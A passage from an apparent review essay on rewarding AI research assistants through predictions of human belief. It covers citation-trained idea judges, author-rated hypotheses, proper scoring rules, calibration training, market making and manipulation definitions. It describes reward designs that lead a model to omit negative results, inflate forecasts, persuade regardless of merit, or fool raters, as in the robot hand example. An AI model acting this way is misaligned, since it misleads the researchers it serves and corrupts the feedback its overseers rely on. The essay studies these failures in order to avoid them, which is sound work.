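Sourati and Evans automated this search by looking for what they call "alien" hypotheses, which are scientifically plausible but which people are unlikely to reach. They measure unfamiliarity by the number of steps between a property and a material in the network, and plausibility by how close the two are in a word embedding of the literature's text. After putting both on a common scale, where 0 is average, they combine them:

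score = w × unfamiliarity + (1 − |w|) × plausibility

The weight w runs from −1 to 1. Negative values favor hypotheses that people will soon think of, and positive values favor those they will miss. Suppose material X scores 1.5 for unfamiliarity and 1.0 for plausibility, while material Y scores −1.0 and 1.5. With w at 0, Y ranks higher, 1.5 to 1.0. With w at 0.25, X ranks higher, 1.13 to 0.88.

As w rose, scientists took longer to reach the hypotheses, if they reached them at all. None of the COVID-19 predictions with w above 0.4 entered a trial during the study. In *Human-aware A.I. helps accelerate scientific discoveries, new research shows*, a University of Chicago news article about the work, Evans explains that scientists succeed when others use their ideas, so they try to "stay close to the pack".

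The quality of the alien hypotheses is harder to establish because, by design, hardly anyone has tested them. Sourati and Evans scored them using physical theory and simulations for the 178 of 404 properties where these were available. For drugs, the score measured how close a compound's protein targets were to those involved in the disease. As w increased, the share of hypotheses that scientists went on to publish fell quickly, while the theoretical scores held up until w was nearly 0.4. The best range for w was usually 0.2 to 0.3. According to the University of Chicago article, alien hypotheses are on average better than human ones, but "better" means a higher calculated score. Laboratory tests of a few dozen of these hypotheses would be much stronger evidence.

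### Learning from citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained one model to judge research ideas and another to propose them. They call their method reinforcement learning from community feedback, with citations as the feedback. They define taste as the ability to recognize and propose ideas with long-term impact, and impact as the number of citations a paper is expected to receive over time.

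Tong and colleagues paired papers from the same subfield with similar dates, and labelled the one with more citations as the winner. They kept a pair only if the gap was at least eight citations and at least 30% of the higher count. Papers with 20 and 12 citations would make a pair, but papers with 100 and 80 would not. This produced 720,341 pairs, about 83% of them in physics. The judge reads both titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning and picks the paper it predicts will have more citations. It receives a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong.

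The 30-billion-parameter judge got 82.7% of 1,000 new pairs right, up from 69.7% before training. These pairs were easier than the training pairs because their citation gaps were larger, but the scoring was stricter. The judge had to pick the right paper whichever one it read first, so random guessing would score only 25%. It did equally well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. Training also improved its accuracy on pairs linked to the same computer scientist and on pairs closely matched by topic, so it had learned more than which authors and subjects are popular.

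It is less clear that the judge learned to recognize good science. It correctly predicted which conference submission reviewers preferred in 88.5% of pairs, though Tong and colleagues had drawn these pairs from the best- and worst-rated papers. It also predicted which paper got more attention online in 86.3% of pairs. The judge might have passed both tests by recognizing either scientific quality or which abstracts attract interest. A developer could test which it learned by having it choose between findings that other teams have replicated and equally cited findings that failed to replicate.

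The second model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. No answer key exists for this task, so Tong and colleagues hold a tournament. The model writes eight ideas, and the judge compares each one with the other seven, making 28 comparisons in all. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

reward = comparisons won / 7

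An idea that wins five of its seven comparisons gets a reward of 0.71. Since every comparison has exactly one winner, the eight rewards always average 0.5, and training favors the ideas that score above 0.5. This method helps because comparing two ideas is easier than scoring one alone, but it gives the best of eight bad ideas the same reward as the best of eight good ones.

Tong and colleagues had three other language models vote on which of two ideas would get more citations, using the same prompt that the judge used in training. The larger trained model beat its untrained version for 81.5% of 200 papers, and a smaller one did for 76.5%. The researchers did not ask scientists to rate the ideas, and nobody tested them in the laboratory.

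Much of that improvement did not depend on citations. When Tong and colleagues ran the tournament with a judge that had no citation training, the larger model still won 73.0% of the time. An untrained model should win half its contests against itself, so the citation labels account for only 8.5 of the 31.5 percentage points gained.

Tong and colleagues defend the vote by reporting that the same three models picked the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. But a real paper describes work that researchers had to do, whereas the idea generator can fill an abstract with whatever wins the vote. The vote could therefore be much less reliable on text from a generator trained to win it.

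### Asking the authors

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists for their judgements directly. They collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and used a language model to extract each paper's research question and background without its answer. From these, 26 language models proposed hypotheses. Each author rated five of the hypotheses for their own paper, scoring novelty, feasibility and probability from 1 to 9, and their willingness to pursue each hypothesis in a new paper from 1 to 7. After careless responses were discarded, 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists remained.

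The probability rating comes close to a degree of belief, since a 5 meant the hypothesis was equally likely to be true or false. But the instructions also said that a probable hypothesis "should be intuitive", so authors may have given a surprising hypothesis a lower rating even if it had good evidence. Bao and colleagues asked for each rating only once, so the data do not show how scientists change their minds.

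They did show what made a scientist prefer one of the five hypotheses to another.

| Difference between two hypotheses | Change in willingness to pursue, on the 1–7 scale |
|---|---|
| One point more probable | +0.31 |
| One point more feasible | +0.13 |
| One point more novel | +0.12 |
| 0.1 more similar to the author's own hypotheses | +0.13 |

Similarity measures how alike two texts are in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. Bao and colleagues call it the strongest single correlate of willingness, because a full unit of similarity adds 1.28 points. But hypotheses about the same question probably differ by much less than a full unit, so one extra point on the probability rating will often matter more. Similarity also affects willingness indirectly, because authors rated hypotheses like their own as more probable and more feasible, though less novel. With direct and indirect effects combined,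 a rise of 0.1 in similarity adds roughly 0.23 points to willingness.

This preference isn't necessarily a bias. The authors had just finished a study, and their own data may have supported the hypotheses that resembled theirs. The effect of seniority is harder to justify. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, even though they rated them about as novel, feasible and probable as other scientists did. All the authors knew that AI had written the hypotheses, so some of this reluctance could be distrust of AI.

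The models also rarely proposed substantive null hypotheses, which predict that an effect people might expect is absent. One example is that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months will not change how they feel about the opposing party. Bao and colleagues found that authors proposed such a hypothesis in 0.8% of papers, while nearly all the models did so in fewer than 0.4%. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had predicted no effect, none of the models did. An assistant built on such models might rarely suggest that the drug has nothing to do with pathway A. Bao and colleagues suspect that models learn this tendency from a literature in which null results seldom appear. Training models to please people could be another cause, but models without that training did not consistently propose more null hypotheses.

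### A model of what authors think

Bao and colleagues used the ratings to train a reward model with 14 billion parameters. It gives each hypothesis a score, and the difference between two scores determines how likely the author is to rate A above B:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted probability that the author prefers A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the hypotheses authors preferred score higher. The model also takes the author's own hypotheses as input, so it can adapt its predictions to a particular scientist. This makes it more like a belief model than the citation judge is, though it still has no rating from before the author read the hypothesis.

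In biology, the model picked the hypothesis that the author had rated higher 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The best general-purpose reward models did little better than chance. Bao and colleagues point out that independent reviewers at scientific conferences agree on which of two submissions is better only 61.0% of the time. The comparison is loose because the reviewers judged whole papers and could not see each other's ideas in advance.

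Ordinary language models were poor substitutes for the authors in judging hypotheses. Their ratings correlated with the authors' at 0.35 at most, and they rarely gave a low score. They also overrated the novelty of AI hypotheses. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave these an average novelty score of 6.67 and gave the authors' own hypotheses 4.36. When choosing between two hypotheses, language models agreed with the authors 53% to 61% of the time, and their choices changed when Bao and colleagues reworded the question.

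These results are a reason to be cautious about the vote that Tong and colleagues used. AI wrote both ideas, so favoritism towards AI writing would mostly cancel out, but the models that voted might still be unable to tell strong ideas from weak ones. They were newer models, so they may be better at telling the difference. A few hundred ratings from scientists would settle the question.

### How a true hypothesis loses

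Suppose the drug actually works because gut bacteria convert it into its active form. A researcher who has spent years on pathway A is choosing between that hypothesis and a new variation on pathway A. The ratings below are invented, but Bao and colleagues estimated the weights.

| | Pathway A variation | Gut bacteria (true) | Difference × weight | Effect on willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to own hypotheses | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 × 1.28 | +0.51 |
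| Probability | 7 | 4 | 3 × 0.31 | +0.93 |
| Feasibility | 7 | 6 | 1 × 0.13 | +0.13 |
| Novelty | 4 | 8 | −4 × 0.12 | −0.48 |
| Total | | | | +1.09 |

The familiar hypothesis scores more than a point higher than the gut bacteria hypothesis on a seven-point scale. It would still score 0.16 higher if the researcher thought both equally probable. To match it, the gut bacteria hypothesis would need a probability rating of about 7.5, which is higher than the familiar hypothesis's own rating.

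The researcher may be making a sensible choice, given what they know, but using their willingness to pursue an idea as the reward creates a problem. Suppose a judge that predicts this willingness runs a tournament between the gut bacteria hypothesis, which is true, and seven variations on pathway A. The true hypothesis loses all seven of its comparisons and earns 0, so training makes ideas like it rarer. The researcher never reads about it, so nobody gives the drug to mice without gut bacteria, and no result shows that the label was wrong. The COVID-19 test has the same problem, because it counted a drug that would have worked as a failed prediction if nobody had tried it.

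Rewarding unfamiliarity instead, with a positive w, would help this hypothesis, but it would help many false ones too, because unfamiliarity is not evidence that an idea is true. The assistant would also need a measure of plausibility that does not depend on what scientists find familiar, such as the result of a chemical simulation or a cheap preliminary experiment.

### Expertise or fashion?

The strongest argument for these labels is that they contain knowledge that is hard to get any other way. A doctor who registers a trial, or a physicist who builds on a paper, has usually judged it against years of unwritten experience, and will waste time and money if the judgement is wrong. The labels are also far more plentiful than measurements of belief. An assistant that ignored this judgement would probably suggest many ideas that any specialist could dismiss at once.

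But the labels reflect familiarity, convenience and fashion as well as merit, and collecting more of them does not isolate merit. A citation counts the same whether the citing paper builds on a result or refutes it. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers go almost uncited for years, and Bao and colleagues warn that their model captures current taste, which will change. Training an assistant on such labels rewards it for winning a whole community's acceptance, which carries much the same risk as sycophancy towards one person. If many researchers relied on the same assistant, it could also narrow the range of ideas that scientists explore.

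The labels are much safer for forecasts than for recommendations. It may help a researcher to know that colleagues are likely to ignore an idea, as long as the assistant reports this separately from its estimate of whether the idea is true. Bao and colleagues made a useful start by training on novelty, feasibility and probability and leaving out willingness to pursue. This doesn't fully remove the influence of familiarity, because authors also rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more probable.

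Developers could easily make some labels more accurate. For the COVID-19 predictions, they could count as successes only the drugs that helped patients in their trials. That would leave far fewer successes to learn from, and those would still include only drugs that someone had chosen to test. To learn about untested drugs, researchers would have to reserve some experiments for plausible hypotheses that the model predicts nobody will pursue.

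## Turning predictions of belief into a training objective

To train an assistant with a belief model, a developer has to turn the model's forecasts into a reward. Depending on the reward, the assistant can learn from the same forecasts either to inform the researcher or to mislead them.

### One case, three rewards

Suppose that, given all the evidence, the claim about pathway A has a probability of 0.2. The assistant can send one of three messages. The first reports all the evidence, the second leaves out some of the negative results, and the third reports only positive ones. An accurate belief model predicts that the researcher will give the claim a probability of 0.2 after reading the first message, 0.5 after the second and 0.8 after the third.

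An acceptance reward could simply equal the researcher's final degree of belief. The assistant would then learn to send the third message.

An accuracy reward also depends on whether the claim is true. A common choice is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the actual outcome. When the reader gives the claim a probability of 0.8, the assistant scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the claim is true and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it is false. Since the claim has a 0.2 probability of being true, the third message has an expected score of 0.2 × (−0.22) + 0.8 × (−1.61) = −1.33.

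| Message | Researcher ends at | Acceptance reward | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the evidence | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.50 |
| Some negative results missing | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Only positive results | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1.33 |

The first message now has the best score. That score is below zero because the evidence leaves doubt about the claim, and no honest message could remove that doubt.

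A third option is to reward the assistant for predicting the researcher's final belief. This is harmless when someone else chooses the message, but an assistant that chooses the message itself can increase its reward by picking one whose readers are easier to predict. Readers of the first message have to weigh conflicting results, so their final beliefs might have a standard deviation of 0.2. The third message is simpler, and its readers' beliefs might have a standard deviation of only 0.05. The assistant's best forecast is the average belief, so its expected squared error is the variance, which is 0.04 for the first message and 0.0025 for the third. The assistant therefore does better with the third message, and would do better with the first if the variances were swapped, whether or not the claim is true.

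*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes a small test for this problem. A system predicts two random quantities that average zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the first, which is a poor guess, the second becomes less variable and so easier to predict. A system may start acting on this incentive to guess badly only after developers change the training method. A sensible precaution is to train the belief model on messages the assistant did not choose, stop updating it, and train the assistant with a separate reward.

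### Acceptance rewards that people have built

Developers have already trained language models to persuade by rewarding them for gaining the listener's acceptance. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (October 2026), Liu, Shen and colleagues trained a small language model to persuade a simulated person in conversations about health, money, work, education and relationships. A larger language model played the person, who had a hidden reason for resisting, such as a firm belief or a dislike of being pressured.

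After each reply, Liu and colleagues asked the simulated person three yes-or-no questions, hidden from the persuader, including whether it was becoming more open to the proposal. They measured its belief as the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", averaged over the questions, and gave the persuader a reward equal to half of any increase. If the average rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the reward was 0.2. A further reward at the end ranged from +3 for full acceptance to −3 for rejection, with an adjustment for another model's rating of the persuader's strategy.

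The trained persuader won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios. The same small model reached 35.8% at best when Liu and colleagues left out the rewards for changes in belief, and the best of five untrained models, which included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 25.8%. Tracking beliefs from turn to turn therefore made the training much more effective, at least against simulated people. None of the three questions was about whether the proposal was good.

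Models of how people revise their beliefs can also be used to train better persuaders. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns criminal trials at London's Old Bailey into a game in which a prosecutor reveals evidence to a court. Cheng and colleagues trained small language models to play the court by following set rules for changing beliefs. Some courts followed Bayes' rule, and others departed from it, for example by giving too little weight to the evidence. This training reduced the models' errors by 26.5% on versions of the rules they had not practiced. They then trained prosecutors against these courts. Prosecutors trained against a variety of courts changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than those trained only against Bayesian ones, even when the court was a different model, GPT-5-mini.

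In this game, the court gains from reaching the right verdict, while the prosecutor gains from a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) defines its reward like the prosecutor's, as the gain from persuasion. An assistant for researchers needs the court's goal of reaching the right conclusion, even though, like the prosecutor, it presents information to someone else who decides.

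### What makes a scoring rule proper

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is proper if, on average, no forecast scores better than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast scores worse. For a claim with true probability p and a reader who ends at q, the expected score is

p × (score if true) + (1 − p) × (score if false)

The expected log score is p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so the score peaks at q = p. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), is also strictly proper, but lower is better. The three messages have expected Brier scores of 0.16, 0.25 and 0.52.

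A scoring rule can look reasonable without being proper. Suppose the developer leaves out the logarithm and rewards the assistant with the probability that the reader gave to the truth. If a claim has a 0.2 chance of being true, a reader who gives it a probability of 0.2 produces an average reward of 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, but a reader who is certain that it is false produces 0.8. The assistant would learn to make readers certain of whichever answer is more likely. Under the log score, the assistant receives an infinite penalty when a reader is certain and wrong.

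The developer only needs to know whether each claim turned out to be true, not that the right probability is 0.2. About one in five claims with this much support will be true, so over many such claims the assistant gets the most reward when readers end up assigning them a probability of 0.2.

### Training on what a reader concludes

In 2024, Band and colleagues used a proper scoring rule to train Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. They called a text linguistically calibrated if its readers can use it to make calibrated forecasts, so that the answers they hold with 60% confidence are right about 60% of the time. Whether a text meets this definition therefore depends on its readers as well as on what it says.

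The training had four steps:

1. Band and colleagues took questions with known answers from TriviaQA, a public collection of trivia questions, and turned each into a request for a paragraph on the topic.
2. They taught the model to express confidence. For each request, the model wrote many paragraphs, and another language model summarized them. If 90% of the paragraphs named the band Alt-J as the answer and 5% named Blur, the summary would state confidence to match. The model then learned to write summaries like these.
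3. They built a simulated reader. A large language model first read some paragraphs and gave forecasts. Band and colleagues then trained two smaller models to imitate it, one to list the answers that a paragraph suggests and the other to give each a probability. This made it cheap to score every paragraph during training.
4. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model with the log of the probability that the simulated reader gave to the correct answer.

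If the reader gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 after reading a paragraph, the reward is −0.11. At 0.6 the reward is −0.51, and at 0.05 it is −3.0. Band and colleagues added two penalties to this reward. One applied when the reader's probabilities did not add up to 1, because a reader that gave every answer 0.9 would always produce a high reward. The other applied when the model's writing moved too far from the summaries of step 2, because long training can produce text that scores well only by exploiting the simulated reader's mistakes.

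Readers of the finished model's paragraphs, both human and simulated, were better calibrated than readers of paragraphs from a version trained only for factual correctness, and they answered new trivia questions at least as accurately. Without further training, the model also improved simulated readers' calibration on science exam questions and expert-written biomedical questions. Readers' calibration error was about as low with this small model as with versions of GPT-4, although GPT-4 had far more knowledge.

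Good calibration does not require much knowledge. The trained model, when asked for a biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, wrote that it was unsure whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland, but he was born in South Africa. Band and colleagues also noticed that their calibrated models made vaguer claims in biographies, and vague claims are easier to get right. A researcher might prefer a precise claim at 60% to a vague one at 95%, but the vague one would do better under a score that counts only right and wrong claims.

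### From the reader's confidence to the model's own

*LACIE* (2024) took a similar approach soon afterwards, with a simulated listener who accepts or rejects each answer. The training objective depends on both whether an answer is right and whether the listener accepts it. In a test on trivia questions, people accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model and just as many right ones. The model learned to hedge and to say "I don't know". It also learned to use an authoritative tone when it was right, which seems risky because people have no way to check whether the tone is justified.

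Most of the later work drops the reader and trains the model to state its own confidence accurately. A model that earns a reward only for correct answers has a reason to guess when it is uncertain, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains. The method in *Beyond Binary Rewards* therefore adds a Brier penalty. If the model gives an answer with confidence q, then

reward = 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right

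reward = −q² if it is wrong

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the reward here uses the Brier score instead of the log score. Suppose the model's best answer has a 0.6 chance of being right. Under the Brier version, giving that answer with a confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. With a log penalty, the honest attempt earns an average of 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, and the deliberately wrong answer still earns 0. So although the log score is proper, adding it to a reward for correct answers can give the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. Band and colleagues' reward avoids this problem because it depends only on the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer, which a deliberately wrong answer doesn't raise.

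When a model only has to give a probability, the choice between proper scoring rules seems to matter less. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested models trained with different rules on 965 new forecasting questions. All were better calibrated than the untrained model. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, and the one trained on the log score had the best log score and the lowest calibration error. However, the models also generated different amounts of text during training, which could explain some of these differences.

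Other projects train different parts of the output. *LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to attach a confidence score to each statement in a long text. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of the Brier score directly to the words a model uses to state its confidence. According to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a method called DCPO trains a model's reasoning and its stated confidence separately, because training both with one reward can make accuracy and calibration conflict.

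All this helps an assistant reach 0.2 itself, but a researcher who distrusts the assistant may still end up at 0.4 after reading its well-calibrated "20%". Only a reward that depends on the researcher's final belief would reflect that difference, but such a reward can also encourage the assistant to exaggerate when the researcher is too cautious.

### The need for known answers

Computing any accuracy reward requires knowing the correct answer. Trivia questions have known answers, but researchers mostly want help with questions that don't. One solution is to collect claims that were open in 2020 and have since been settled, show the assistant only the evidence available in 2020, and score a simulated reader's conclusions against what is now known. Developers would have to use a model that was not trained on the later results. The training would also cover only claims that someone chose to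 test, a weakness shared by rewards based on citations.

Waiting for answers to current questions creates another problem, because the assistant's advice can change the answers. Proper scoring rules assume that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome. That assumption is safe when the question is how a drug works, but not when it is whether a project will succeed. Suppose a project has a 0.3 chance of success if the assistant forecasts 0, and the chance rises linearly to 0.8 if the assistant forecasts 1, because encouraged researchers work harder. A forecast of 0.6 is accurate, since it makes the chance 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, and its expected log score is −0.67. A forecast of 0.8 is too high, since it raises the chance only to 0.7, but its expected score is −0.64. The assistant scores higher by being overoptimistic because a likely success is easier to predict than one with a chance near 0.5.

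In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that when a forecast can influence the outcome, the best-scoring forecast generally isn't the forecaster's real belief. In their simulations, the error was often more than 5 to 10%. For yes-or-no questions, they found scoring rules that bring the best forecast as close as desired to an accurate one, provided the forecast's influence is limited, but they proved that no scoring rule can do this for questions with more than two possible outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had already shown that strictly proper rules can reward experts for manipulating outcomes, and had proposed a simple class of rules that doesn't.

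### Market making

Hubinger's market making replaces the known answer with a forecast of what a person will eventually conclude. Suppose the first model starts by predicting that the researcher will end at 0.87, the right conclusion from two positive runs of the drug test. The second model gets more reward the more it changes this prediction, so it brings up the three negative runs. The prediction falls to 0.10, and the second model gets a reward of 0.77. The researcher then reads all the arguments and gives a final answer, and the first model's reward depends on how close its predictions were to that answer. After enough training, the first model should predict 0.10 from the start.

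The second model must optimize only for its reward in the current round. Otherwise it could get more reward by revealing evidence in small pieces and moving the prediction up and down repeatedly. Hubinger thinks developers could check whether the model meets this requirement more easily than they could check for plans that extend across many conversations, though nobody has shown how to do it reliably.

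The main objection is that the most persuasive argument may be misleading. Suppose such an argument raises the researcher's probability from 0.2 to 0.8, and no reply brings it back down. The prediction will then settle at 0.8, and the developers will have trained a model to predict the researcher's mistaken belief. Hubinger answers that later rounds can expose a bad argument, especially if the second model can question the earlier version of itself that made it. This works if a convincing rebuttal exists and the researcher can follow it, which is least certain for difficult research questions.

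The predictions might also never settle. Suppose a person wants to know how many of 100 coins landed heads and counts each unseen coin as half a head. Every coin the second model reveals changes the person's estimate by half a head. If it always reveals all the coins, the first model learns to predict the true total and the second earns no reward. It can earn more by revealing coins at random, so that the first model can't predict what the person will see. Hubinger replied that he has in mind a short-sighted second model, which wouldn't take account of how the first will adapt. The disagreement is about what training would produce, and an experiment with coins could do much to resolve it.

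Some questions also take people too long to settle. Someone in 1690 asking whether liberal democracy was a good idea would have needed to consider centuries of argument. A model trained on questions that people settle in an afternoon might handle such a question badly, and Hubinger acknowledges that nobody knows what it would do.

*From Competition to Coordination* tested a simplified version in 2025, without a person or any training. The same language model played both roles. It answered a question, wrote an argument to shift its own answer, and answered again, repeating this for up to ten rounds and stopping early if its last three answers were within 0.2 of one another. Across five sets of questions on facts, common sense and ethics, Qwen models became about 6 to 10 percentage points more accurate on average. Medium-sized models improved the most, with gains of 11 to 18 points for one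 with 8 billion parameters. Other model families gained less, and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, got worse on four of the five sets.

Considering objections therefore often helps a model correct itself, although some of the gain may come from having another chance to answer. The test did not address the main objection, because it included no deceptive arguers and no human readers. The obvious next experiment would include both.

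### Helping people reason, then imitating them

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed imitative generalization, which uses people's judgment to generalize from questions with known answers to questions without them. In the standard illustration, every husky in a set of labeled dog photos happens to be standing on snow. A model could learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that a photo shows a husky if its lower half is white. Both rules fit the labeled photos, but the second fails for a husky on grass.

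The method searches for a set of notes that people find plausible and that help them label the photos correctly. In symbols, it looks for the notes z with the highest value of

log(how plausible people find z) + sum of log(probability that people using z give to each correct label)

If both rules fit equally well, but people think the wolf rule is 1,000 times as plausible as the snow rule, the wolf rule wins. People then use the winning notes to label new photos, and a model learns to imitate their answers. In the drug example, the notes might explain how to interpret conflicting test results, and developers could check the notes against drugs whose mechanisms are already known. Researchers would then apply the notes to pathway A, and the assistant would learn to give the same answers as the researchers.

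Here the notes have to help people make correct predictions, whereas a model that explains its own answer can write an explanation that sounds good but played no part in producing the answer. But the search also favors notes that people already find plausible, so a true but strange theory would start at a disadvantage. Strong enough evidence could overcome that disadvantage, just as it can outweigh a low prior in Bayes' rule.

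The method is a research proposal, and its supporters say serious questions remain. The biggest question is what form the notes should take. Notes that contained everything a large model knows might be too long for anyone to read, and some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. The notes could instead be a neural network with labels for what its parts detect, but then someone would have to make sure the labels were correct.

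### Using a belief model to interpret feedback

A belief model can also help developers interpret people's feedback without trying to change their beliefs. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, begin with a simulated robot hand that was learning to grasp a ball. People watching videos of the hand sometimes approved when it was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding the ball. Ordinary training would reward the hand for moving in front of the ball. Lang and Forré would use a belief model to infer that the viewers thought they had seen a grasp, and would reward grasping instead.

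In their theory, a person's rating is a sum over features, each weighted by how strongly the person believes it is present. For example, a programmer might give 2 points to code that works and subtract 5 if it has a security flaw. If the programmer misses a flaw in working code, they rate it 2. A system trained as if the programmer had seen the flaw would learn that flaws do no harm. With a belief model, the developer knows that the 2 points were for working code alone, so the rating contains no information about flaws. If the programmer then notices a flaw in another working program and rates it −3, the developer can calculate that a flaw lowers the rating by 5 points, and correct the first rating from 2 to −3.

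The programmer therefore has to catch some flaws, but not all of them. If the feedback never depends on a feature, nobody can infer from the feedback how much people care about that feature.

The same correction could weaken the assistant's incentive to create false impressions through selective reporting. A researcher who sees only the two positive runs may rate the report highly because they believe it covers every run. A developer with a good belief model would count that rating in favor of complete reports, not reports that omit three negative runs.

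Lang and Forré's work is theoretical, and the hard part is getting the belief model. They suggest using a capable AI model to represent what actually happened. To represent what the person thinks happened, they suggest either prompting the same model to think like a typical evaluator or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal. A mistaken belief model could also lead developers to explain away a justified complaint. Developers could reduce this risk by asking some raters directly what they believed about the work they were rating.

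### Predicting the world without an audience

LawZero, a nonprofit research organization founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes a Scientist AI whose training leaves out the audience. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training assistants to please people makes them care, in a minimal sense, about the effects of what they say, and that this leads to sycophancy. It proposes instead a Predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true.

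*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out two main requirements. First, the training data must separate facts from claims. If a paper says that the drug acts through pathway A, the data record only that the paper says so. The statement that the drug acts through pathway A is separate and unobserved, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability. A model trained to imitate text would instead learn to repeat the paper's claim. The best explanation for the claim may be that it is true, or it may be something else, such as authors publishing only their positive results.

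Second, training must not depend on the effects of the Predictor's answers. Developers can't reward it for convincing anyone or choose between versions by how well they did after release. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose, plays for Brazil, and throws the game. The Predictor may forecast the effects of publishing its answer if someone asks, but training doesn't reward it for causing them. When publishing an answer would change the outcome, a separate program looks for a forecast that stays accurate after publication. For the project whose chance of success depends on encouragement, that forecast is 0.6.

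The separate program also decides whether to release an answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much publishing the answer would raise the chance of serious harm compared with publishing nothing, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all those with about the same training error, multiplied by the most that training could increase that share. For example, if one in a million were dangerous and training could make them 100 times as common, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. Nobody has measured the real numbers. Bengio and colleagues argue that both the share and the increase are small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which nothing in the training rewards. The proof doesn't cover honest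 mistakes or deliberate misuse. Bengio and colleagues also specify what separating facts from claims has to achieve, but they give no finished method.

In the three-message example, the Predictor would supply a research assistant with the 0.2 and have no incentive to give 0.8 instead. Its answers can include supporting statements, each with its own probability, which a researcher could check individually. But it has no information about what this researcher already knows or is likely to misread, so something else has to write the message. A developer could have a second model write it, using a belief model to find the clearest wording, and reward that model for bringing readers to the Predictor's probability. This reward doesn't require known answers, but the second model would be rewarded for passing on any error in the Predictor, and it would have an incentive to influence the reader, which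 the Predictor doesn't.

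## When the trained assistant informs and when it manipulates

Rewarding an assistant based on a researcher's final belief gives it an incentive to influence that belief. Teachers also influence beliefs, usually without complaint, so the question is which kinds of influence are manipulation. Philosophers define manipulation in several ways, and the same advice can be manipulation under one definition but not another.

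### What counts as manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews the main definitions of manipulation and finds that they depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. It has intent, in the paper's sense, if it acts on that incentive through something like planning, whether or not it has a mind. An assistant with a belief model easily meets this standard, because it predicts what the researcher will believe after each possible message and chooses a message for its effect. But it does the same when it chooses the most informative message, so intent can't distinguish manipulating from informing.

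*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intent to an AI system based on its designers, its purpose as a product, its user or its foreseeable effects. Belief models make those effects much easier to foresee. If a developer's own model forecasts that readers who see only the two positive runs out of five will end with a belief of 0.87, the developer can hardly claim that the readers' mistake was accidental.

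Another definition is that manipulation bypasses the target's reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a strict version of this definition misses guilt trips and exaggeration, which don't bypass reason completely, and a loose version wrongly includes graphic warnings about smoking. A researcher who reads about two positive runs and applies Bayes' rule has reasoned well, so under the strict version nobody has manipulated them. The philosopher Moti Gorin proposes instead that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. That would cover an assistant that reports the two positive runs whatever the other three showed.

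Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a similar definition for AI, covering systems that covertly steer users toward a hidden objective. On this view, even accurate advice may be manipulative if the researcher doesn't know that a belief model helped choose it. One objection is that nagging and peer pressure can be manipulative even though they are open. Another, from Carroll and colleagues, is that it is unclear whether people need to know only that a system is operating, or also how it makes decisions or how its developers trained it.

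Under a definition based on harm, an act is manipulative if it leaves a person worse off than they would otherwise have been. Showing a researcher only the two positive runs would be manipulation if pathway A turned out to be wrong, but not if it turned out to be right. The answer also depends on the alternative used for comparison, since partial evidence may be better than silence but worse than a full report. Few philosophers, if any, think harm is the only thing wrong with manipulation, because manipulation can benefit the person being manipulated.

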